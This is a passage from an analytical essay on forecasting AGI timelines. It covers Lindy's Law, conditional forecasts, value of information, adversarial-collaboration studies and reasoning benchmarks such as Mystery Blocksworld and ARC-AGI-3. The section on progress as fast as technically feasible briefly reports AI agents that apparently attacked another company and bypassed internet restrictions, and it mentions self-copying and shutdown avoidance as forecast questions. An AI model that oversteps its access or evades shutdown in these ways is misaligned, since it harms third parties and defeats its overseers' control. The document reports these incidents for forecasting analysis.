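If the last comparable advance came t years ago, the median wait for the next one is t years, and there is a 25% chance that it comes within t/3 years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for its equal is nine years, with a 25% chance of three years or less. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so the median wait for its equal is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of a little over five years or less. There is therefore a 25% chance that the advance comes within three to five years, depending on which precedent is used, and believers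 in language models expect AGI at about that time anyway.

This is very close to the sunrise rule that Davidson took from Laplace and then modified, except that it counts from the last breakthrough, and it has the same weakness. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have given a 50% chance of an equally large advance by 2019. The rule can also be far too optimistic long after a breakthrough. In 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, it would have put the median date of the next big advance at 1985, but on Alexander's list that advance came in about 2010. The rule would have given a 21% chance of a wait that long, so the miss doesn't refute it. Deep learning came about 43 years after multi-layer networks, but the transformer came only 7 years after deep learning. With so few cases, the data are consistent with almost any view of how long the next wait will be.

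Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries come first. He replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they mature, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. He therefore regards the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait. Davidson's work gives this reply some support, since his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he counted research effort instead of years.

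A new paradigm would also need time to mature. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says companies spent most of those years scaling up and wouldn't have to repeat that work. A laboratory willing to bet on a new idea in 2030 could quickly train a system based on it, with enough computing power for a model the size of a human brain. This assumes the new kind of system can use the chips and data that companies have collected for language models.

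Lindy's Law estimates when an advance as large as the transformer will arrive, but that advance might not supply what AGI needs. If the forecaster for 2035 accepts the 50% chance of such an advance by then, and thinks that half of those cases would lead to AGI in time, the second branch becomes 25%. Increasing confidence from 65% to 80% then raises the total from 48% to 53%, so the condition still matters, but less than it did with a 15% branch.

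Alexander also argues, independently of Lindy's Law, that new paradigms have let scaling continue after old ones stopped turning computing power into results efficiently. Language models still improve with scale, he says, so companies have no reason to risk an alternative. If progress stalled, they would spend a few months trying existing proposals, and growth would resume where it stopped. He concludes that extrapolating from language models is the best way to forecast AI, even if language models never become AGI.

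Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, gives reasons to doubt that the switch would go so smoothly. Ruthenis expects none of the known methods to reach AGI. Like Chollet, Ruthenis thinks that language models succeed mainly on problems whose solutions resemble something in their training data. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, makes the model reliable in fixed settings where a program can check its work, but the gains don't spread far beyond those settings. Ruthenis also takes the elaborate scaffolding around models as evidence that they lack any real capacity for independent action, since simple early agents such as AutoGPT would otherwise have brought it out.

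Ruthenis expects no visible stall in progress, because benchmark scores keep rising, models become more useful, and companies have the money and the motive to present each gain as a step towards AGI. If that is right, the signal that Alexander relies on may never come, and companies would have little reason to look for alternatives while their existing models kept improving on the measures they watch.

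In the bear case, Ruthenis explicitly said that the other predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that Epoch AI had declared the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark saturated. Ruthenis had mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, so that result alone is weak evidence against the bear case. A stream of important new mathematics from language models would be much stronger evidence, because it would come closer to solving mathematics.

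Another argument for a long delay is that nobody knows how many abilities language models still lack. People often propose that only one is missing, such as a memory that lasts between sessions or the ability to keep learning after training ends. A person who lost and then regained such an ability would recover because they still have the other mental machinery that makes it useful. A language model may not have that machinery. A model that kept training on new data with today's methods might still need far more examples than a person to form a new concept, in which case fixing the first fault would reveal another.

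The usual reply is that memory and continual learning explain most of the failures people see. By the 2030s, researchers will also be able to run many experiments on networks as large as the human brain, which should make the missing ideas easier to find. Neither side can show how many ideas are missing, and an unsure forecaster should probably spread the second branch's probability over several decades.

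Yet Ruthenis, who makes the bear case, doubts that many insights remain to be found and estimates that AGI will take "5-15 years, at a rough guess", rather than several decades. From early 2025, that means 2030 to 2040. Someone who considered each of those years equally likely would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, even assuming that every known method fails. That is higher than the 40% given by the second forecaster above, for whom the condition hardly mattered.

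To justify a second branch as low as 15%, a forecaster therefore needs a reason to expect a slow search, in addition to the claim that language models cannot become AGI. For example, several ideas may be missing, and people may have to find them one after another without much help from AI. General reasoning is a crux for dates in the 2030s if a forecaster holds that view, but it matters much less to someone who agrees with Alexander or accepts Ruthenis's rough guess. Even a decisive benchmark result should change that person's dates only modestly.

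### Progress as fast as technically feasible

Forecasters sometimes publish dates for only one scenario. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made explicit that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, leaving out the chance that governments or other forces slow it down. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a median year for AGI that applies only if AGI arrives before 2100.

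The AI Futures Project had not been clear about this before. Its supplementary documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns of this kind, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some had assumed the opposite. Part of any difference between the group's older and newer dates may therefore come from the definition.

The group considers the conditional forecast more informative than one that also guesses how likely various slowdowns are. The conditional forecast suits readers who can influence whether a slowdown happens. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions for a similar reason. Officials who hear only that an event has a 20% chance learn little about whether any policy would change that chance. They would learn more from forecasts of how AI would develop under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements.

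An overall forecast also has to cover the case where the condition fails. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by some date at 50% if nothing slows development and 10% if something does, and the chance of no slowdown at 80%. The overall probability is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Then a model does extremely well on a demanding test. The forecaster raises the 50% to 60%, but also expects the result to alarm governments and companies, and so lowers the chance of no slowdown to 60%. The overall probability falls to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%.

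The conditional forecast has risen by ten points while the overall forecast has fallen by two. With these numbers, the overall forecast would have risen only if the chance of no slowdown had stayed above 64%. A journalist could therefore correctly report that the forecaster had moved AGI closer or further away, depending on which forecast the journalist cited.

The link between capability and slowdown already has real examples. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, which the company announced in August after finding that its agents had probably attacked another company. OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

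Such a condition also makes a forecast harder to score. If a long slowdown occurs, nobody will know when AGI would have arrived without it. Even a short pause makes progress slower than feasible, though perhaps by only a few weeks, so it is unclear whether the forecast still applies. Unless forecasters state in advance how much delay would void their forecast, they can excuse almost any missed date by saying the condition was not met.

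### Measuring what a question is worth

Forecasters can choose from many possible conditions, some of which deserve more attention than others. The value of a crux is how much a forecaster expects the answer to the smaller question to change the larger forecast. This depends on both the size of the possible changes and their probability, so a question whose answer could overturn a forecast is worth little if the forecaster is already nearly certain of the answer.

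In the first 2035 example, the forecast starts at 44%. If the forecaster learned for certain whether models scale, it would move to 60% with probability 0.65 or to 15% with probability 0.35. The expected size of the change is 0.65 × 16 + 0.35 × 29, or about 20 percentage points. For the forecaster whose second branch is 40%, it is about 9 points.

Researchers usually measure the change as a reduction in uncertainty. The standard measure is entropy, written H and counted in bits. For a yes-or-no question it is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and falls to 0 at certainty in either direction:

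H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If p is the current forecast, q is the probability that the answer to the smaller question is yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the forecasts after a yes and a no, the value of information is:

VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

The first forecaster's question about whether models scale is worth about 0.146 bits by this formula. Knowing for certain whether AGI will arrive by 2035 would remove all 0.99 bits of uncertainty in the forecast, so the question is worth about 15% of the maximum. With the 40% branch, its value falls to about 0.026 bits, or less than 3% of the maximum.

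A benchmark has less value to a forecaster than knowing whether the condition it tests holds, because its result is only evidence about the condition. Suppose a high score has a probability of 60% if models scale and 20% if they do not, as in the earlier example of a good test. The first forecaster's probability would rise from 44% to 53% after a high score and fall to 37% after a low one. The benchmark's value is about 0.02 bits, or 2% of the maximum. It removes very little of the uncertainty about the date, even though a high score has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the condition matters a lot to the forecaster.

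### An adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, a team including Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock tried to find out what would bring people with opposing views of AI closer together. They reported the experiment in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) and in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to identify the source of their disagreement. This one concerned existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, not the date of AGI. The team defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

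The team recruited 22 people. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists on the subject. The 11 sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on general questions. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions, mostly answerable by 2030, that might change the other side's mind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

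| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Neither side moved much towards the other. Even the fall from 25% to 20% was partly due to events outside the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had started getting from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out.

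Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. This fits what Sarma and colleagues say about AGI forecasts, that people with similar training in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions from the same data.

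Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, a milestone close to AGI. They disagreed about what would follow and how fast, so learning that such AI was certain to arrive this century would have done almost nothing to settle their argument.

The best question the Forecasting Research Institute found for reducing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would report, before 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%. People discuss near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities far more often, but answers to those questions did not seem likely to reduce the disagreement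 much.

Some questions were more useful for informing one person's forecast than for settling the dispute. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was 5 to 10% as informative to them as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. For example, a concerned participant might put the chance of the catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some other event at 20%, then lower the 25% to 6.2% if that event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. But the concerned group's most informative questions were about making AI systems safe, while the sceptics' were about deadly technologies and AI systems seeking power, so an answer that changed one group's forecasts would often leave the other's unchanged.

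The lack of movement is weaker evidence than it may seem that argument can't change forecasts. The team chose people who already disagreed strongly, and many had presumably heard the main arguments before. A consistent forecaster should not change much on hearing a familiar argument again. People new to the subject might respond quite differently. The researchers similarly argue that if one answerable question could be expected to close most of the gap, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

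The participants also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Some of this may be conformity, but the researchers think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. So when several well-known people move their AGI dates together, they may be reacting partly to one another. Counting each as a separate observation would then exaggerate the evidence.

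### Better questions from interviews

A second project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), looked for better questions by interviewing 21 specialists on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The team asked each person to name events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that person's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecasts would change if it did or did not occur. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with branches showing how the forecast would change in each case.

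For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison had a higher value of information than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in forty if there were no real difference. Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

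Even so, the values were small. The best question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and the world responding ineffectively, was worth 6.3% of the maximum on average. One about revenue from deep learning was worth 1.7%. Among the popular questions, a long-running bet on whether a computer would pass a version of the Turing test was worth 0.27%, and a question about when machines would match human intelligence was worth 0.14%.

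The last two might be excellent questions for someone forecasting the date of AGI. They scored badly here because these superforecasters could learn almost nothing about extinction from them. A benchmark result can be valuable for one forecast about advanced AI and nearly worthless for another.

These ratings record how people expected their views to change, and nobody has yet checked whether they would change that way. The researchers hope to find out in 2030, when the first questions are due to resolve. The samples were tiny, and the forecasts were hard to make because the probabilities were very low and people had little time for each one.

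Such estimates can be fragile. The specialists thought extinction more likely if AI systems had first deprived many people in some country of rights or assets. A reader pointed out that such an event might instead frighten governments into acting, which would make extinction less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six specialists had given forecasts at each point in the tree. In the adversarial collaboration, however, the concerned group said that escalating deaths or damage caused by AI would lower their estimates. The results might differ because the people or the wording of the question differed.

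### CruxBench and the movement of markets

Both projects relied on people to predict how they would change their minds. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) examined changes that had already happened. The team took 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. They left out sports, cryptocurrency and weather because most markets on those subjects were unsuitable. For each question, eight language models read the same news articles and each proposed a smaller question that should be settled within a given 30-day period. Another model then used the news to determine whether and when each smaller question was settled, and the team compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after.

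A market reveals only the change that followed the answer that came, never the change that the other answer would have caused. The researchers therefore could not calculate the value of any single question. Instead they scored each price movement from p to p′ with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

p′ log₂ (p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂ ((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

This is zero if the price stays the same, and larger for larger movements. Its average over the possible answers equals the value of information, provided that today's price is the average of the prices that may follow. This condition is conservation of expected evidence again. The team checked it on 2,088 cases and found that, whatever the starting price, the average later price was within one percentage point of the starting price.

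| Source of the smaller question | Average value, in bits |
|---|---|
| Best moment in the period, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (the lowest of the eight models) | 0.009 |
| Random moment in the period | 0.007 |

For scale, a market that moves from 50% to about 57% scores 0.016 bits, and one that moves from 50% to about 55% scores 0.007. Only the three models at the top of the range did significantly better than picking a moment at random. The best model's questions scored only about an eighth of the hindsight figure, though that figure is not a fair target, because some of the largest movements came from surprises or noise that nobody could have foreseen.

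Dai and colleagues also tested whether the answers improved forecasts by giving three other language models the same news, with and without one smaller question and its eventual answer. With questions from Claude Opus 4.6, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Questions from GPT-5.4 helped much less, although the markets had moved nearly as much around them. Many of GPT-5.4's questions were about announcements and statements of intent, which may move a price without revealing much about the outcome. Likewise, the amount forecasts move after a piece of AI news is a poor guide to how informative the news was.

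The researchers could not always tell what had moved a price, since other news may have arrived on the same day. Their questions were also about events settled within months, with money at stake and constant new information. Forecasts of AGI have none of these advantages, so the figures don't apply to them directly.

Small differences in wording greatly changed how well a question scored. For a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1 generated one about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The market moved sharply when the police arrested two people, and the first question scored 0.135 bits. The second scored only 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, when traders had already taken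 most of the news into account. Similarly, if forecasters have already changed their minds when a model reaches 70% on a benchmark, a question about whether it will reach 90% may be settled too late for them to learn much from the answer.

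## Tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems

A high score is weaker evidence of general reasoning if the model could have got it from memory. Several groups have tried to rule this out by disguising familiar problems or inventing new ones. In June 2024, eggsyntax doubted that language models were capable of general reasoning, based mainly on three such tests: Blocksworld, a set of trip-planning and scheduling problems, and ARC.

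### Blocksworld and its disguises

Blocksworld is an old planning exercise. In one problem, a blue block sits on an orange block, and a red block and a yellow block are beside them on the table. The goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. A hand can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. The solution takes four actions: unstack the blue block, put it on the table, pick up the orange block, and stack it on the blue one.

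Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University included 600 problems like this in PlanBench, a benchmark it built in 2022. Each problem has three to five blocks and takes two to 16 actions to solve. But a model's training data may include a great deal about stacking blocks, so the group also wrote a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. Picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and a block on top of another "craves" it. A problem might state that object b craves object c and ask for a plan that makes c crave b. The rules and solutions stay the same, so a system that works only from the stated rules should do equally well on both versions, while one that relies on remembered examples should do much worse on the disguised version.

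*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compares earlier models with OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

| Version of Blocksworld | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Renamed, no solved example in the prompt | 0.8% | 52.8% |
| Renamed, one solved example in the prompt | 4.3% | 41.6% |
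| Names replaced by random strings | 0% | 37.3% |
| Plain, but 20 to 40 actions long | not reported | 23.6% |

*LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (eggsyntax, 2024) gives the best earlier score on the plain version as 57.6%, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached with one solved example. Llama 3.1 405B had reached 62.6% without one. The difference hardly matters, because the important result was o1-preview's jump on the renamed problems. Earlier models had moderate success on the plain problems and almost none on the renamed ones, as they would if they relied on memory. eggsyntax raised several published probabilities in response to o1-preview's results.

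o1-preview still had clear weaknesses. It solved fewer than a quarter of the longer problems, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 actions. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognized 27 of them as impossible and produced a complete but useless plan for 54.

eggsyntax objected that the renaming conflicted with normal English usage, in which objects do not feast on one another, and that a person would find the random strings nearly incomprehensible. A low score might therefore reflect confusing language more than an inability to plan. But GPT-4 still solved only about 10% of the problems when the researchers gave it a dictionary that translated the strange terms back into blocks, so confusing vocabulary alone does not explain the earlier failures. eggsyntax suggested repeating the experiment with disguises that read like ordinary English.

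Another objection is that o1-preview used far more computing power on each answer. Running it on a hundred problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and 44 cents for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost. These differences matter to anyone choosing a planning tool, but eggsyntax replied that the question was whether language models are capable of general reasoning at all, and that companies would pay for expensive answers to valuable problems such as AI research.

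### Later models on harder planning problems

Models soon began to solve the longer problems too. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems in a set chosen to be hard for conventional planners. Two such planners, limited to five minutes per problem, solved 46% and 27%.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made a more careful comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since extended it to newer models. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. They also made a version of each problem with random strings in place of all the names.

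| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Removing the names reduced DeepSeek-R1's successes by about 40% but Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only about 6%. Disguising the problems therefore affects the strongest model much less than it affected models in 2024.

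However, Gemini's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognized four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. It never identified the other four in that reasoning. Disguising the domains reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been much larger in the unrecognized domains. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can plan from stated rules. It does not show that the model could have done so without training on many other planning problems, and the written reasoning may not include everything the model recognized.

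In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion, which they kept in a revision with models from 2026. They found no clear evidence that models derive plans logically or keep track of the state of the problem. More than half of the invalid plans broke the rules at the first action. However, their results average frontier models with small open ones such as Qwen3 8B, and they discarded about a third of the expected plans because the model timed out or produced nothing they could parse. The average success rate on ordinary Blocksworld was 30%, far below what o1-preview had achieved two years earlier.

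The results for the satellite domain are more informative. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each produced valid plans 39% of the time. Across all models, the success rate was 57% when the prompt stated the problem in a formal planning language with one solved example, but only 3% when it used plain English without an example. The smaller models solved almost none of these problems in any format, so the three frontier models must have solved well over half of the formally stated ones and failed mainly on the English versions. Either the English prompts left something unclear, or the models' ability to plan depends heavily on the problem's wording.

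Corrêa and colleagues used the formal language throughout, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. A fall from 57% to 3% would be surprising in a person who understood the problem, though such a person might also prefer one wording to another. This sensitivity to wording counts against calling the ability general, even if the planning is sound.

Armony and colleagues also compared the mistakes of older and newer models. Swapping object names or reordering actions often turned a short invalid plan from a 2025 model into a valid one, as though the model had retrieved the right template and filled it in wrongly. The same repairs helped much less with the 2026 models. This is consistent with newer models relying less on copying templates, though the researchers do not claim to know what replaced it.

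### Scheduling and long puzzles

Scheduling and trip-planning problems test whether a model can satisfy many constraints at once. In a typical scheduling problem, the model must find a time when several people can all meet, given when each is busy. A trip-planning problem might include the cities a traveller wants to visit, the available flights and the length of each stay. In mid-2024 eggsyntax cited a paper in which language models did badly on such problems.

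A commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* soon pointed out that the paper contained quite a few errors, and eggsyntax added a warning. Such errors can make a test nearly worthless as evidence of a model's limits, because even a perfect reasoner will fail a question that has no solution or a wrong answer key. Later work on a wider range of planning problems found that o1-preview did substantially better than earlier models, but the improvement was less dramatic than on Mystery Blocksworld.

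*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, used increasingly long puzzles to argue that reasoning models have a limit. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so the same simple method takes 63 moves for six disks and 1,023 for ten. Adding disks therefore makes the puzzle longer without changing its logic. The researchers found that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed beyond a certain puzzle size, even when the prompt gave the method.

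A rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers, and that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Even a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete a ten-disk puzzle, which takes over a thousand moves, only about 36% of the time. People would also make mistakes if they had to write out that many moves by hand. The collapse is good evidence that those models could not carry out very long procedures reliably, but weaker evidence that they did not understand them.

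Later models have done better on problems that require many steps. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that on Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size, GPT-5-mini succeeded 73% of the time by itself and 91% of the time within a system built around a formal planning language. Corrêa and colleagues found that models produced valid plans of several hundred steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729.

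### The ARC puzzles

Unlike Blocksworld, ARC gives each puzzle its own rule, so there should be no familiar problem to disguise. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the first grids might contain closed green outlines, and the second grids the same outlines filled with yellow. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that young children have, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside.

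François Chollet published the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who took the set's private test scored 97% and 98%. The puzzles are therefore solvable, but two people are too few to establish what an average person would score.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 9% on a public set of the puzzles and o1-preview scored 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 21% without o1-preview's long reasoning, so o1-preview's score is much weaker evidence of a new ability than its result on Mystery Blocksworld.

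In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competitions, announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. Chollet had told Patel that language models would quite possibly be on track for AGI if one reached 80%, and the higher score passed that mark. But he had required that nobody train the model to anticipate the test, and OpenAI had trained this version on most of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are partly meant for training, and the scored puzzles were different, but under Chollet's condition the result did not settle whether language models were on track for AGI.

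*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the version of o3 OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. In a later comment on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax noted that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed the competition's 85% target on ARC-AGI-1 by December 2025. Closed models like this one were not eligible for the grand prize.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used puzzles that combine several rules or depend on context. People needed about five minutes per puzzle, compared with half a minute on ARC-AGI-1. Every puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two ordinary people. The released o3 could solve half of ARC-AGI-1 but scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where the designers treated anything below 5% as noise. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. The company Poetiq raised this to 54% with software that made the model repeatedly check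 and refine its answers, which increased the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31.

Chollet and colleagues also found evidence that models had trained on ARC data. ARC files store colours as numbers, but the prompt for their official test mentions neither ARC nor which colour each number represents. Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote in its reasoning, correctly, that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, which it must have learned from its training data.

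A model that knows the colour code must still solve the puzzle, and it could have learned the code from public ARC material, which had been online for years. The more serious concern is that a developer could have a model generate ARC-like puzzles, check its solutions with a program, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat the process millions of times. Each private puzzle would then closely resemble some training puzzle, even if no private puzzles had leaked. Chollet and colleagues believe that training on similar puzzles caused models to overfit to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it, but they cannot say how much this raised the scores.

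### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

The third version replaced static puzzles with small games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, played by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A player might press a key, see a shape move, discover that it cannot pass through certain cells, and work out that the level ends when the shape reaches a matching one. Later levels combine the rules learned in earlier ones. The designers kept the scored games private and made them deliberately unlike the 25 public ones.

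Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered including it only if at least two of them completed every level. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful player needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a actions, its score for that level is:

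level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline to complete a level gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%. A model could score 62.7% overall by completing every level with about a quarter more actions than the baseline, or by playing some games very well and failing others.

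At the release in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The scores then rose quickly, up to those of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September:

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test at launch | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official test | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to none | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
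| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model on the same private games, both published on the same day in September. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The difference comes from what the model could remember between turns. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model doesn't have to work things out again. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

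Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. TNW also notes that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

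The 62.7% score is better for forecasting progress from one model to the next because other models took the test under the same conditions. The higher score is more relevant to whether the model can work out unfamiliar rules. A person playing the games remembers their own earlier thinking, and without that memory a model's score depends on its note-taking as well as its reasoning. The adapter would also count as scaffolding, so a forecast about language models with scaffolding should take it into account.

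ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the Provider Adapter only in terms of general functions, preserving reasoning and shortening conversations, which would be useful in many kinds of work. Other harnesses are written for particular games. Researchers at Duke University built one with access to three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game from the full public set, but the model stayed at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence in a result like the 97.1% comes from the people who wrote the harness.

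The size of the harness effect also means that the earlier failures were partly due to models forgetting their reasoning, not just to an inability to learn unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official test had understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. In one game, no leading model had got beyond the first level, but Sol completed all six when it could keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, but Astra's two official scores later supported its main point.

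Some high scores deserve less trust than others. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the software project Strands Agents reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness. The claim is unverified, and its significance depends heavily on which games were played. The Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

Astra's result is much stronger evidence than that. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called it a "meaningful step change" on novel environments, in a statement quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize also reports that Astra described the games' mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it invented, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter. The remaining doubt is whether Astra was trained on similar games. A developer could have generated large numbers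 of them, as it could with the earlier puzzles, and a private test set cannot rule this out.

### Invented domains and practical work

ARC also leaves open whether success at abstract games carries over to anything else. In *Numberwang* (January 2025), eggsyntax and a collaborator began testing something closer to science, namely whether models could work out the laws of small, invented domains. Such a domain might consist of a hidden rule about lists of numbers, which the model investigates by proposing lists and learning whether each one fits. Because the researcher invents the domain, its laws do not appear in any textbook.

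The overview *General Reasoning in LLMs* states that models could do this kind of research, but not reliably. Looking back in December 2025, eggsyntax, who had still not published the full results, added that the models succeeded only up to some level of complexity. The finding is evidence of some degree of general reasoning, but without success rates it can't support a large update. The laws of an invented domain may also resemble puzzles that a model has seen, even if nobody has written down those exact laws.

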